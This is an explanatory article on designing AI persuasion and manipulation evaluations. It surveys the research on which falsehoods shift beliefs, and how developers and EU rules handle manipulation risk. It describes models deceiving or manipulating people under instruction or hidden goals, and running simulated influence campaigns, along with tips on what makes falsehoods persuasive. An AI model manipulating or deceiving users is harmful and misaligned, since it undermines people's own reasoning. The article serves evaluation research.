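# Which falsehoods change beliefs, and how to design AI persuasion evaluations around them

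## What a persuasion evaluation is for and what it measures

A persuasion evaluation tests how far an AI system can change what people believe, prefer or do. Usually, volunteers talk with a chatbot or read something it wrote, and researchers then compare their opinions with those of people who did neither. Some AI developers run these tests on their own models, and academic researchers run them to learn how AI persuasion works. A European code of practice now commits its signatories to assess the risk of manipulation from their most advanced models.

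The result of a persuasion evaluation depends a good deal on which claims the evaluators ask the model to argue for. Suppose one team has a chatbot argue that the Moon is made of cheese. Participants don't change their minds, and the team reports that the model is harmless. A second team has the same chatbot argue that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which is also false, but which many people heard from a parent and half believe. Participants' belief in the claim rises sharply, and the team reports an alarming result. Both teams may have run their trials flawlessly, but they learned mostly that people resist an absurd claim and accept a familiar one, and little about the model.

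### The basic trial

Each participant first rates a claim, often on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). This rating is the baseline belief. The researchers then assign participants to groups at random. One group meets the stimulus, which is the claim, text or conversation under test, while a control group gets something else or nothing at all. Then everybody rates the claim again. If the exposed group moves on average from $E_0$ to $E_1$ and the control group from $C_0$ to $C_1$, then

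$$\text{belief change} = (E_1 - E_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

For example, if the exposed group goes from 40 to 55 and the control group goes from 40 to 44, the exposure made a difference of 11 points, not 15. The other 4 points came from whatever changes people's answers when they are asked the same question twice. Without random assignment, the result could also reflect differences between people who would choose to discuss their knuckles with a chatbot and people who wouldn't.

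*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) shows why a persuasion trial needs a control group. In the trial, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six widely used models. Most discussed policy proposals, while about a quarter, the control group, chatted about travel. Opinions were more spread out after the policy conversations, with a statistically significant rise in the standard deviation of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 (p < 0.01). But the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07), so the trial doesn't establish that the policy conversations polarised people.

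In the same trial, individual participants shifted by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on proposals about AI. These averages don't measure efficacy (how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with the AI, relative to a comparison group), because they count movement in either direction and subtract nothing for the control group. Someone who wavers between 6 and 7 from one survey to the next is counted as shifting by a full point.

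The meaning of an efficacy figure also depends on what the control group does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a set of nine studies at Google DeepMind, gave the control group information cards chosen to favour one of two options. Its efficacy figure therefore measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided reading. If the control group instead has a chat about travel, efficacy includes everything a person learns about the topic being tested. The same chatbot would probably score higher against the travel chat than against the cards, so an efficacy figure means little unless the reader knows what the control group did.

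### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence that aims to change someone's belief or behaviour. It includes rational persuasion, which is their term for giving people sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by playing on a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The definition of persuasion excludes coercion, which restricts a person's options, and nudging, which rearranges how the options appear.

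Take a chatbot that sells a food supplement. If it describes a well-run clinical trial and the customer finds the trial convincing, that is rational persuasion. If it works on the customer's fear of ageing until they stop asking questions, it manipulates them, even if every sentence is accurate. If it invents the trial, it deceives them. (So does a chatbot that deliberately uses a misleading true statement, an accurate statement selected or framed so that people draw a false conclusion.)

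The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a language model, but an evaluator can mostly avoid the question of what a model intends. When a person has instructed the model to mislead, the intention is that person's. A model that simply gets a fact wrong has not deceived anyone under this definition, although the user may end up just as mistaken.

Definitions differ on whether manipulation must have a bad outcome. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's public account of the same research, King (2026) describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices and beneficial persuasion as helping them make choices in their own interest. Under the paper's definition, manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. It also does "outcome harm" if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person. A chatbot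 that frightens a smoker into quitting with invented statistics would be manipulative under the paper's definition but fits neither of King's categories. The paper's definition is more useful for designing a test, because process and outcome need different instruments.

Efficacy measures outcomes, and propensity measures process. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work, and researchers measure it by counting those tactics in transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues report that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success. Developers therefore can't rely on reading transcripts instead of recruiting thousands of people, because a model that uses few recognisable tactics can still influence people strongly.

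Efficacy also has a limitation, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate the effect of manipulative tactics from the effect of ordinary argument. This matters less when the test claim is plainly false, since anyone who moves towards the claim moves away from the truth, whatever the tactics. Contested policy questions have no such standard, so Hewitt and colleagues propose using deliberative polls as one. In a deliberative poll, randomly sampled citizens read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and pollsters measure their opinions before and after. If chatbots change people's opinions in roughly the same way, their influence looks more like informing than manipulating.

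Opinion shifts after the chatbot conversations correlated with those from earlier deliberative polls (p = 0.02 for the political questions, p = 0.01 for the questions about AI), while the travel group showed no such association. The authors caution that shifts in the same direction can come from quite different mechanisms. The comparison is also possible only for proposals that have been through a deliberative poll, and the study had 65 of these.

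All of these trials measure only a narrow part of persuasion. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) treats persuasion as a loose family of abilities that includes building relationships, capturing attention and making some topics unpleasant to think about. A trial that asks people to rate one claim before and after one conversation will miss nearly all of these abilities.

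### Three meanings of "outrageous"

Outrageous falsehoods are appealing test material because a model arguing for one is indisputably misleading people. But "outrageous" covers several properties that vary independently.

Plausibility here means how likely a claim seems to the people being tested before anyone argues for it, whether or not it is true. For example, a day on Venus is longer than a Venusian year (the planet takes about 243 Earth days to turn once and 225 to go round the Sun), but people who haven't heard this are likely to think it is nonsense. Evaluators can measure plausibility only by asking people like those they will test, and the answers may differ between countries. Akbulut and colleagues ran their trials in the UK, the US and India and warn that results from one region may not hold in another.

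False claims differ in how far they are from the facts. The claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains is wildly wrong, yet it is still commonly repeated as fact. A claim that the Eiffel Tower is 340 metres tall is off by about ten metres. Distance is easy to define for numbers but harder for a claim like the one about knuckles, because an evaluator has to decide what would count as nearly true.

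A claim can also be emotionally shocking. The old story that people swallow eight spiders a year in their sleep is disgusting and false, yet many people who repeat it seem to find it believable. The claim that the Moon is made of cheese is as far from the facts as a claim can get, but it upsets nobody.

An evaluator who compares "outrageous" claims with "mild" ones and lets all of these properties differ can't tell which of them affected the result. If the outrageous claims fail to persuade, it might be because people found them unbelievable, because the shock made people wary, or because the model had no real evidence to use.

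### What the result will be used for

Before choosing claims, evaluators need to decide how the result will be used. A person may instruct a model to mislead others, a model may manipulate people without being told to, or it may make ordinary mistakes that users believe. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, lists these separately as possible sources of risk: the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive; the tendency to use such capabilities harmfully; and the tendency to "hallucinate" or produce misinformation.

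**Deliberate misuse.** Here an adversary picks the claims, and an adversary with any sense picks ones that work. The stimuli should be claims that such a person might plausibly choose, which means believable fabrications and misleading true statements as well as bold inventions, and the model should have instructions to persuade as well as it can. The average over all claims is then the wrong number to look at. Suppose a model argues for ten false claims, moves nobody on nine of them and moves people by 20 points on the tenth. The average is 2 points, but a propagandist would use the tenth claim and forget the rest. (A single high score among ten may also be luck, so the evaluators should test that claim again on new participants before reporting it.)

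Signatories of the Code commit to drawing out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. In a persuasion evaluation, this commitment applies to the choice of claims as well as to the prompts and tools people usually associate with it. A team that gives a capable model a claim almost nobody could be persuaded of will underestimate the model, as it would with a bad prompt.

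To test for **unprompted manipulation**, evaluators need conversations in which manipulation would help the model do its task but nobody has asked for it, such as one with a customer trying to cancel a subscription. Giving the model a list of false claims to argue for would spoil the test, because that already instructs it to mislead. The main result is the model's propensity to manipulate.

Akbulut and colleagues come close to this with a condition they call non-explicit steering, in which the model gets a hidden goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive, and chooses its own tactics. In explicit steering, they tell the model to use manipulative tactics, and King reports that the models were most manipulative in this condition. The hidden goal is realistic, since a company may well give its sales chatbot one, but it still pushes the model in one direction. Hewitt and colleagues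 didn't instruct their models to persuade. The models still shifted opinions, though the shifts were modest compared with those in earlier research where models were told to persuade.

A test of a model's ordinary errors should use errors the model really makes. Evaluators can collect questions that people ask, record the model's wrong answers, and show those to participants while a control group sees correct answers or none. The model's errors determine how plausible the stimuli are. Picking out the most ridiculous ones would misrepresent the risk, because users are likely to notice a ridiculous answer and miss a slightly wrong date. How often the model errs matters as much as how far each error shifts beliefs. If a model answers 2 questions in 100 wrongly and each wrong answer moves its reader 30 points towards something false, the average shift is 0.6 points per question. Frequency hardly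 matters for a propagandist's claim, because the propagandist can repeat it at will.

A result from one of these tests is little help in predicting results on the other two. A model's high efficacy when instructed to persuade shows what a bad actor could do with it, but not whether it would ever mislead an ordinary user.

### How developers use the results

Google DeepMind has tied its tests to a formal threshold. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework as a "Critical Capability Level", a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where additional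 severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

If a model reaches it, Google DeepMind's rules generally allow release to outside users only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable, supported by a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough). The company also recommends somewhat stronger protection against theft of the model. It argues against the most expensive protection because, in its view, this kind of harm would unfold slowly and society has other defences.

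The threshold mentions behaviour as well as beliefs, so belief ratings alone are not enough to establish whether a model has reached it. By "additional" harm the company means additional to a world without generative AI. This makes the control group's information cards a sensible choice, since they stand in for what people might have read anyway. The threshold gives no number, so nobody outside the company can tell how many points on a belief scale would count as "substantially", and linking those points to severe harm is a matter of judgement. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes the update overall but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

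In April 2025 OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's process for tracking severe risks. A beta version had listed it as one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons threats and model autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, required a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

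Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and an anonymous safety researcher who found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's argument that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria "entirely unpersuasive".

In May 2026 OpenAI again addressed harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The company published it to show how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. For the other three, OpenAI estimates severity and probability and sets out tiers of capability. It sets out no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and says that many manipulation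 risks are best handled by monitoring after release.

This argument has some merit for influence operations, where the damage depends on how many accounts an operator controls and how far the posts travel, since trials with volunteers measure neither. But monitoring shows what people do with a model and seldom shows whether readers believed the output, and an ordinary user who picks up an error from a chatbot has broken no rule that a monitor would flag. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework again. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, and none mention persuasion.

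Anthropic also treats persuasion differently in its two safety frameworks. According to Anthropic, the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety commitments, cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. They don't include persuasion, and the evaluations under that policy in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 follow the same list. The company's Frontier Compliance Framework does cover harmful manipulation. Anthropic published it to comply with SB 53, a California law that requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks.

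*Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of an evaluation from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a simulated social media platform, with moderators, on which the model tries to run an influence campaign from start to finish. The evaluation measures whether the model can do a propagandist's work. It has no human audience, so it can't show whether people would believe the campaign.

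### What European rules ask for

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues quote it, bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these "cause or are likely to cause... significant harm". No ethics board would let evaluators cause significant harm to volunteers, so a trial can't directly produce the outcome that the law is about. Akbulut and colleagues instead use small, safe changes in belief and behaviour as an indicator, and point out that a low level of harm to each person could still add up across a society. The results of such a trial can inform an argument about whether significant harm is "likely", but they don't settle the question on their own.

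The Code of Practice places more demands on evaluators. It is voluntary, and developers of the most advanced models can follow it to comply with their duties under the Act. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter say they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that those companies must always assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation.

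The Code's definition is broader than the one in the Google DeepMind paper. It covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers. It gives particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. Because the definition includes persuasion, efficacy is relevant evidence even when the transcripts contain no recognisable trick.

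For a full risk assessment, signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Random assignment and a control group provide much of the internal validity. External validity means that the result holds outside the laboratory, and even a carefully randomised trial falls short if it tests claims that nobody would believe or that no propagandist would bother using. Signatories also commit to giving evaluation teams enough time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most methods) and, with some exceptions, to using independent outside evaluators.

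The Code does not specify which situations to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories discussed at its third meeting how to define realistic scenarios for harmful manipulation. The examples were chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content.

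## Choosing how believable the false claims should be

In any situation evaluators test, participants will dismiss false claims that are too absurd, and if most participants already accept a claim, the model has little room to raise belief in it. If the average baseline belief is 85 out of 100, even a perfectly persuasive model could add only 15 points.

Experiments on misinformation offer some guidance on the range in between. Most used articles, headlines or pictures, which can't answer a reader's objections. A claim that fails as a headline might do better when a chatbot argues for it, as chatbots have done for conspiracy theories. The results below are therefore a starting point for choosing claims, but don't predict how a conversation would go.

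### Partly false and fabricated articles

In July 2020, communication researchers showed 1,490 German adults news articles about Covid-19. They randomly assigned each participant to read accurate, partly false or fabricated versions of two articles, one about migrants and one about runners. The accurate article about migrants reported that refugees had arrived by bus in Mannheim and had kept to the distancing rules. In the partly false version, the same refugees stood too close together. In the fabricated version, they held illegal parties with loud music and barbecues. The accurate article about runners said there was no evidence that they were as dangerous as some people assumed. The partly false version said that two metres was not enough distance from a runner, and the fabricated version called runners "extremely dangerous".

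Participants rated how credible they found each article and how much they agreed with it, both on scales from 1 to 7. The table compares the two false versions with the accurate one, giving the published regression coefficients first and then what they imply for a reader with average prior attitudes.

| Rating | Partly false, published | Fabricated, published | Partly false, average reader | Fabricated, average reader |
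|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants: credibility | −0.53 | −1.55 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Migrants: agreement | not significant | −1.59 | – | −0.3 |
| Runners: credibility | −1.05 | −1.78 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Runners: agreement | −1.02 | −1.74 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The two sets of figures differ because the researchers' model lets an article's effect depend on the reader's prior attitude, which they measured on a scale from 1 to 7. In such a model, the coefficient for a fabricated article describes a reader whose prior attitude is zero, and nobody can score zero on this scale. (The researchers could have shifted the scale so that zero meant average, but then the standard errors would probably be about 0.1, and they are about 0.2.) To find the effect on an average reader, multiply the average attitude by the interaction coefficient and add the result. For the credibility of the fabricated article about migrants,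 this gives

$$-1.55 + 0.30 \times 3.54 \approx -0.5$$

Readers found the fabricated articles less credible than the partly false ones on both topics, but the gap for an average reader was only 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

The interaction coefficients show who was less put off by fabrications. For each extra point on the scale of anti-immigration attitudes, the fabricated article gained 0.30 points of credibility and 0.37 points of agreement relative to the accurate one (p < 0.001 for both). The partly false article gained 0.12 and 0.06, neither statistically significant. For runners, prior attitudes helped both false versions, but helped the fabricated one more. On these figures, anyone who scored above about 4.3 on the anti-immigration scale would agree with the fabricated article more than with the accurate one. A team that happened to recruit only such people might conclude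 that fabrications persuade best.

These ratings don't measure belief change, because participants didn't rate the claims before reading and there was no control group that read about something else. Agreement is also hard to compare across versions, because the versions assert different things. For example, a rating of 4 for the accurate article means the reader half accepts that the refugees kept their distance, while a 4 for the partly false article means the reader half accepts that they didn't. Readers agreed about equally with these two articles, so the partly false one may well have been persuasive, but the ratings don't show how much it changed anyone's beliefs.

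The researchers also acknowledge that the versions may have differed in how negative or extreme they were, as well as in accuracy. An article that calls runners "extremely dangerous" might put readers off through its tone alone. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes five experiments in which researchers added openers such as "Shocking!" to headlines. Readers believed those headlines less at first, but their belief grew later. The German participants gave all their answers in a single survey, so their ratings could capture only the initial doubt.

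### Why the partly false articles were harder to correct

About half of the German participants then read a fact-check of each article. The fact-checks worked well at making the false articles less credible. Relative to accurate articles, they raised the perceived inaccuracy of the partly false articles by 2.08 points (migrants) and 2.20 points (runners), and that of the fabricated articles by 2.77 and 2.69 points.

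Agreement changed less. Fact-checks lowered it only for the fabricated articles, by 0.79 points for the one about migrants (p = 0.026) and 0.68 for the one about runners (p = 0.010). The coefficients for the partly false articles were 0.01 and 0.07, and neither was close to significant. The adjustment for prior attitudes matters here too. For an average reader, the drop after the fabricated article about migrants shrinks to about 0.2 points, while the drop for runners stays near 0.6. The result for migrants is therefore weak, which fits the study's conclusion that the fact-checks left attitudes towards migrants unchanged.

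It might seem that readers simply took less notice when a fact-check said "partly false". But 72% of those who had read a partly false article correctly recalled the fact-checkers' verdict, compared with 66% of those who had read a fabrication. The survey questions suggest a better explanation. By "agreement" after the fact-check, the researchers meant agreement with four statements about the future, such as an intention to keep a greater distance from runners. A reader can accept that an article was wrong about the two-metre rule and still prefer to give runners a wide berth in a pandemic. (False information can also go on affecting people's reasoning after a correction they accept, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.)

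Evaluators who plan to correct participants' beliefs after the trial should consider that the false claims that least damage a message's credibility may also have the largest effect on beliefs that remains after correction.

### Blatant errors in memory experiments

Fabrications may do worse partly because people notice them. Psychologists have studied this for decades in eyewitness research. In a typical experiment, people watch a staged crime, read an account of it with false details, and then answer questions about what they saw. Many report the false details as their own memories, which psychologists call the misinformation effect.

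In 1979 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus reported that participants did not accept a detail that blatantly contradicted what they had seen. For example, a witness who has watched a thief take a bright red wallet is likely to notice when an account calls it brown. Loftus also reported that participants who encountered the blatant error became less susceptible to subtler errors in the same account. Researchers often cited this result, the "inoculation effect", as evidence that spotting one blatant error works like a warning.

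O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, failed to replicate either result. Their first experiment closely repeated the original, with one group encountering four subtle errors and another encountering the same four plus a blatant one. The second showed the event as a video instead of slides, and some participants took a memory test before encountering any errors. They analysed the data in many ways, and most of the analyses, but not all, showed no significant benefit from the blatant error.

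In a response in the same issue of the journal, *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, Loftus (2025) interprets the replication as suggesting that even blatant misinformation can influence people and weaken the link between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy. So evaluators shouldn't assume that an absurd claim will put participants on their guard, or that it will have no effect of its own. But witnesses in these experiments could compare the error with something they had seen, which people usually can't do when they hear a false claim about knuckles or vitamins.

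Researchers have even planted memories of impossible events. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which a doctored Disney flyer led 16% of participants to remember shaking hands with Bugs Bunny at Disneyland. This can't have happened, because Bugs Bunny belongs to Warner Bros. But it can still seem plausible to people who don't think about who owns the character, since meeting cartoon characters is a normal part of visiting a theme park.

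An event that seems ordinary to one audience can seem odd to another. In *Planting False Childhood Memories*, researchers read descriptions of childhood events to 22 Jewish and 29 Catholic students. Two of the events had never happened, one involving a Catholic ritual and the other a Jewish one. Seven Catholics and no Jews remembered only the Catholic event, while three Jews and one Catholic remembered only the Jewish event. The numbers are tiny, but they illustrate why evaluators need plausibility ratings from the population they will test.

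Plausibility doesn't always make this much difference. In *The effect of plausibility and suggested event frequency*, Otgaar and several co-authors misled 103 people about what they had said in an earlier survey. A more plausible event produced stronger false beliefs than a less plausible one when the researchers suggested that it had happened once, but not when they suggested that it had happened repeatedly. Ratings of false memory did not differ with plausibility.

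False claims about the world are closer to what a persuasion evaluation tests. In *Pilgrims sailing the Titanic*, Hinze, Slaten and colleagues (2014) gave people stories containing factual errors and later tested their general knowledge. Readers relied less on implausible errors, like the one in the title, than on plausible ones. Wertgen and Richter (2020) describe plausibility and source credibility as cues that readers may use to guard against misinformation. A team that wants to study plausibility should therefore keep the apparent source the same for every claim. If the absurd claims seem to come from someone unreliable and the moderate ones from a doctor, the team can't separate the effect of plausibility from the effect of the source.

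### Realistic pictures

Adding a picture to a claim can make it more believable. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 40 headlines with pictures. Twenty were true and came with real photographs. The other 20 were false, and the researchers had written them to fit AI-made images. The topics were harmless, such as animals and strange phenomena. On scales from 0 to 10, participants first rated how realistic and how surprising each picture was, then how much evidence it gave for the headline. Later they rated how much they believed the headline.

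For false headlines, each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29 points more. How surprising the picture was had no clear association with belief (b = −0.01, p = 0.69). This gives some support to treating surprise and plausibility as separate properties of a stimulus, since a picture can surprise people without making them doubt what it shows.

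The researchers used existing images and asked participants to judge how realistic each one was, rather than assigning realism at random. An image that looks unrealistic may show an unlikely event, and people might doubt that headline with any picture. To separate the effect of the image from that of the event, an evaluator would have to pair the same headline with a more realistic and a less realistic image and randomly assign which one each person sees.

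Corrections worked about equally well whatever the picture. Average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13 after the corrections, and neither realism nor evidence strength predicted how much belief remained. This is compatible with the German result because the two teams asked different questions. Guo and her co-authors told participants to rate each headline based on the correction they had just read. The German team asked about intentions and policies, which are harder for a correction to change. The German fact-checks also worked on the narrower question of whether the article was accurate.

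Plausibility may affect how well people remember whether a claim was true or false, even when they were clearly told. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* (Ford and Nadarevic, 2025) discusses an experiment by Vorms and colleagues in which people learned whether statements were true or false and were later tested on them. Among plausible statements, they correctly identified the true ones significantly more often than the false ones. If this holds in a persuasion evaluation, participants who learn at the end of a session that a plausible claim was false could be more likely to misremember whether it was true.

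In the picture study, a separate group of 150 people rated their belief in the same headlines without first judging the pictures. They believed the false headlines more than the people who had judged the pictures did (4.41 against 4.14, p = 0.041), and the true headlines about as much. Judging a stimulus carefully may make people more sceptical of it, though the difference was small and the researchers ran the two groups as separate experiments. It is safer to collect detailed ratings of stimuli from people who won't take part in the main trial.

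### When one claim affects the next

Some experiments with headlines suggest that an absurd claim early in a session makes participants easier to fool later. The inoculation effect, which did not hold up, would have predicted the opposite. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* reported in 2024 on five experiments by Reed Orchinik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues, with nearly 5,500 U.S. participants. The work was then a preprint awaiting peer review.

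In one experiment, participants rated 60 invented headlines from a pool of 300 that the researchers had written to vary in plausibility. Another used real headlines that Snopes had fact-checked. In two others, participants simply read a long list of headlines, as they might on social media, and then judged a short list of new ones. In every experiment, participants were more likely to believe milder falsehoods on unrelated subjects if between 58 and 80 per cent of the headlines in the stream they saw were implausible or false. This happened among both liberals and conservatives, and belief in plausible headlines rose whether or not they were true.

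One explanation is contrast. People may be judging each claim partly against the others they have just seen, so a headline about a rare pink dolphin seems reasonable after a run of headlines about alien senators.

This contrast effect could distort a persuasion evaluation, depending on what the control group does. Suppose participants rate a moderate claim, talk with a chatbot about several absurd claims and then about the moderate one, and rate the moderate claim again. The contrast with the absurd claims may raise the second rating. If the control group reads the same absurd claims without the chatbot's arguments, comparing the groups removes some of that increase. If the control group chats about travel instead, the team will attribute the whole increase to the chatbot's persuasiveness.

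The effect may not be reliable, though. In an undergraduate thesis, *Misinformation Across Generations*, Da Silva (2025) tested whether the effect depends on age but did not find the effect itself. Participants read 15 headlines, either nine or one of them implausible, and then judged three false headlines of middling plausibility (one was about pink dolphins in the Philippines). Average belief on a five-point scale was 2.64 after the set with nine implausible headlines and 2.60 after the set with one.

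This result is weaker evidence against spillover than it sounds, because Da Silva had only 189 participants and three test headlines. The estimated effect was 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.12, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.3. A rise of 0.3 would be about a third of a standard deviation, enough to spoil a comparison between two chatbots. Participants also read far fewer headlines than in the experiment with 60, and contrast may take longer to build up. Orchinik's experiments deserve more weight because they were larger and there were more of them, but neither result is settled. Evaluators can check for spillover fairly easily in the evaluation itself.

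### Messages written to be true or false

The comparisons so far have been between milder and wilder falsehoods, but a persuader can also use true information. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) compared messages that their writers intended to be true with messages they intended to be false, in four experiments with 4,607 participants in all. Two experiments were a "persuasion game", in which writers tried to convince others of a claim, and two were an "attention game", in which they tried to attract as much attention as possible (Setionago, 2026, *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*). Writers were randomly assigned to use information they believed to be true, use information they believed to be false, or write what they liked. People wrote the messages in one experiment of each kind, and the language model GPT-3.5 wrote them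 in the other.

A separate group of participants rated messages written to be true as more persuasive, and those messages moved their beliefs further towards the claim. Messages written to be false often moved readers away from it.

The experiments don't separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of low plausibility, so they don't show that lies in general persuade poorly. The writers did not have to make their falsehoods believable, and raters found the messages written to be false less truthful. A half-true message that readers believed might have done as well as an honest one. The preprint, *Truth Wins*, describes the more persuasive messages as "created with the intent of being true", so the messages also differed in their writers' intent, and a writer who means to tell the truth can still be wrong.

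In a test of deliberate misuse, the model should be free to choose its evidence, as a propagandist is. Writers who had this freedom mostly stuck to the truth, and being less truthful to attract attention didn't make people more willing to share their messages. If evaluators order a model to support a false claim using only false statements, they may get clumsy messages that backfire, and they will underestimate what the model could do by mixing accurate facts with one well-placed falsehood.

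Setionago reports that raters found GPT-3.5's messages more persuasive than human-written ones, particularly when the model was told to be truthful. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may be better at writing believable falsehoods. The experiments also did not test repetition or source credibility. Repetition can make even a far-fetched statement seem truer (the illusory truth effect), so testing people after a single reading may underestimate how persuasive falsehoods can be.

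### Setting the plausibility bands

Together, these experiments give good reason to expect that a false claim's plausibility affects how easily it misleads people, and some reason to expect that this effect differs from person to person. None of them identifies a level of plausibility at which people are easiest to mislead, so it makes sense to test several levels and report results for each.

A team might sort its claims into three bands by average baseline belief out of 100: low (below 10), moderate (25 to 45), and high (60 to 75). These limits are arbitrary, but every evaluation that aims to measure efficacy should include at least one moderate band, because participants doubt those claims enough that their belief has room to rise, but not so much that they stop listening. If a model moves people by 2 points in the low band and 14 in the moderate one, the team knows that the small effect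 in the low band is due more to the claims than to the model.

Evaluators should sort claims into bands using other people's plausibility ratings rather than their own judgement, because evaluators know which claims are false and have usually spent weeks thinking about them. In Da Silva's pilot study, people each rated the plausibility of 85 real headlines from 1 to 7. She defined plausible headlines as ones describing events the raters "would have an easy time believing", and sorted the headlines into bands by average rating. Fifteen headlines in the implausible band were true, and nine of the 39 in the plausible band were false.

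Each of Da Silva's headlines received between 35 and 42 ratings, which is enough to tell the extremes apart but not to place a borderline claim. On a scale from 0 to 100, individual ratings might have a standard deviation of about 30 points. The average of 40 ratings would then have a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96 \times \frac{30}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

in either direction. This is why the three bands above have gaps of 15 points between them, and why the team should drop claims that fall in a gap. Four times as many raters would halve the margin. The team should also repeat the ratings for each new round of testing, because a claim that seemed ridiculous two years ago may since have been in the news. In the main trial, participants' own baseline beliefs will show whether the claims landed in the intended bands.

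Claims in different believability bands should otherwise be as similar as possible. "You could see the Great Wall of China from the Moon" and "You could see the Great Wall of China from Mars" are both false, have the same subject and use the same neutral tone, but most people will find the first much easier to believe. Pairs like this avoid the problem with the German articles, in which the wilder version was also angrier.

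When a team tests a model's ordinary errors, it can't choose how believable they are, but it can still have people rate them and can report the results by band. A model whose errors are mostly in the moderate band could mislead more users than one that makes the same number of ridiculous errors.

The simplest way to prevent spillover is to give each participant claims from only one band. This takes more participants, and a team that can't recruit enough may want to show everyone a mixture. It should then randomise the order of the claims and compare the change in belief in each moderate claim when it comes first with the change when it follows an absurd one. Suppose belief in a moderate claim rises by 12 points relative to the control group when the claim comes first, and by 17 when it follows two absurd claims. The extra 5 points probably come from seeing the absurd claims first, so the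 team should report 12 as the model's efficacy. If the two figures are close, and the trial is large enough to have detected a difference that matters, the team can pool them.

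## Matching claims so that their effects can be compared

A chatbot may argue equally well for an absurd claim and a moderate one, yet shift belief far less on the absurd one. Few people are close to believing the absurd claim, so even a strong argument leaves most of them sure it is false. To compare results across claims, or to compare two chatbots that different teams tested on different claims, evaluators have to separate the strength of the persuasion from people's initial beliefs.

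Psychologists have modelled this for repetition, which is a much simpler kind of influence than conversation. Repeating a statement is much the same treatment whatever the statement is about, whereas a chatbot may have better arguments for one claim than for another.

### How repetition makes statements seem truer

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. In a typical experiment, participants read some statements and rate how interesting they are, then judge the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones. The effect is the difference in truth ratings between the repeated statements and the new ones. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) gives the most common explanation, which is that people process a repeated statement more easily and take that ease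 as a sign of truth. Statements in an easy-to-read font also seem truer, even without repetition.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with a total of 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, it estimated the illusory truth effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Each further repetition of a claim adds less. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the largest increase in perceived truth came from the second encounter.

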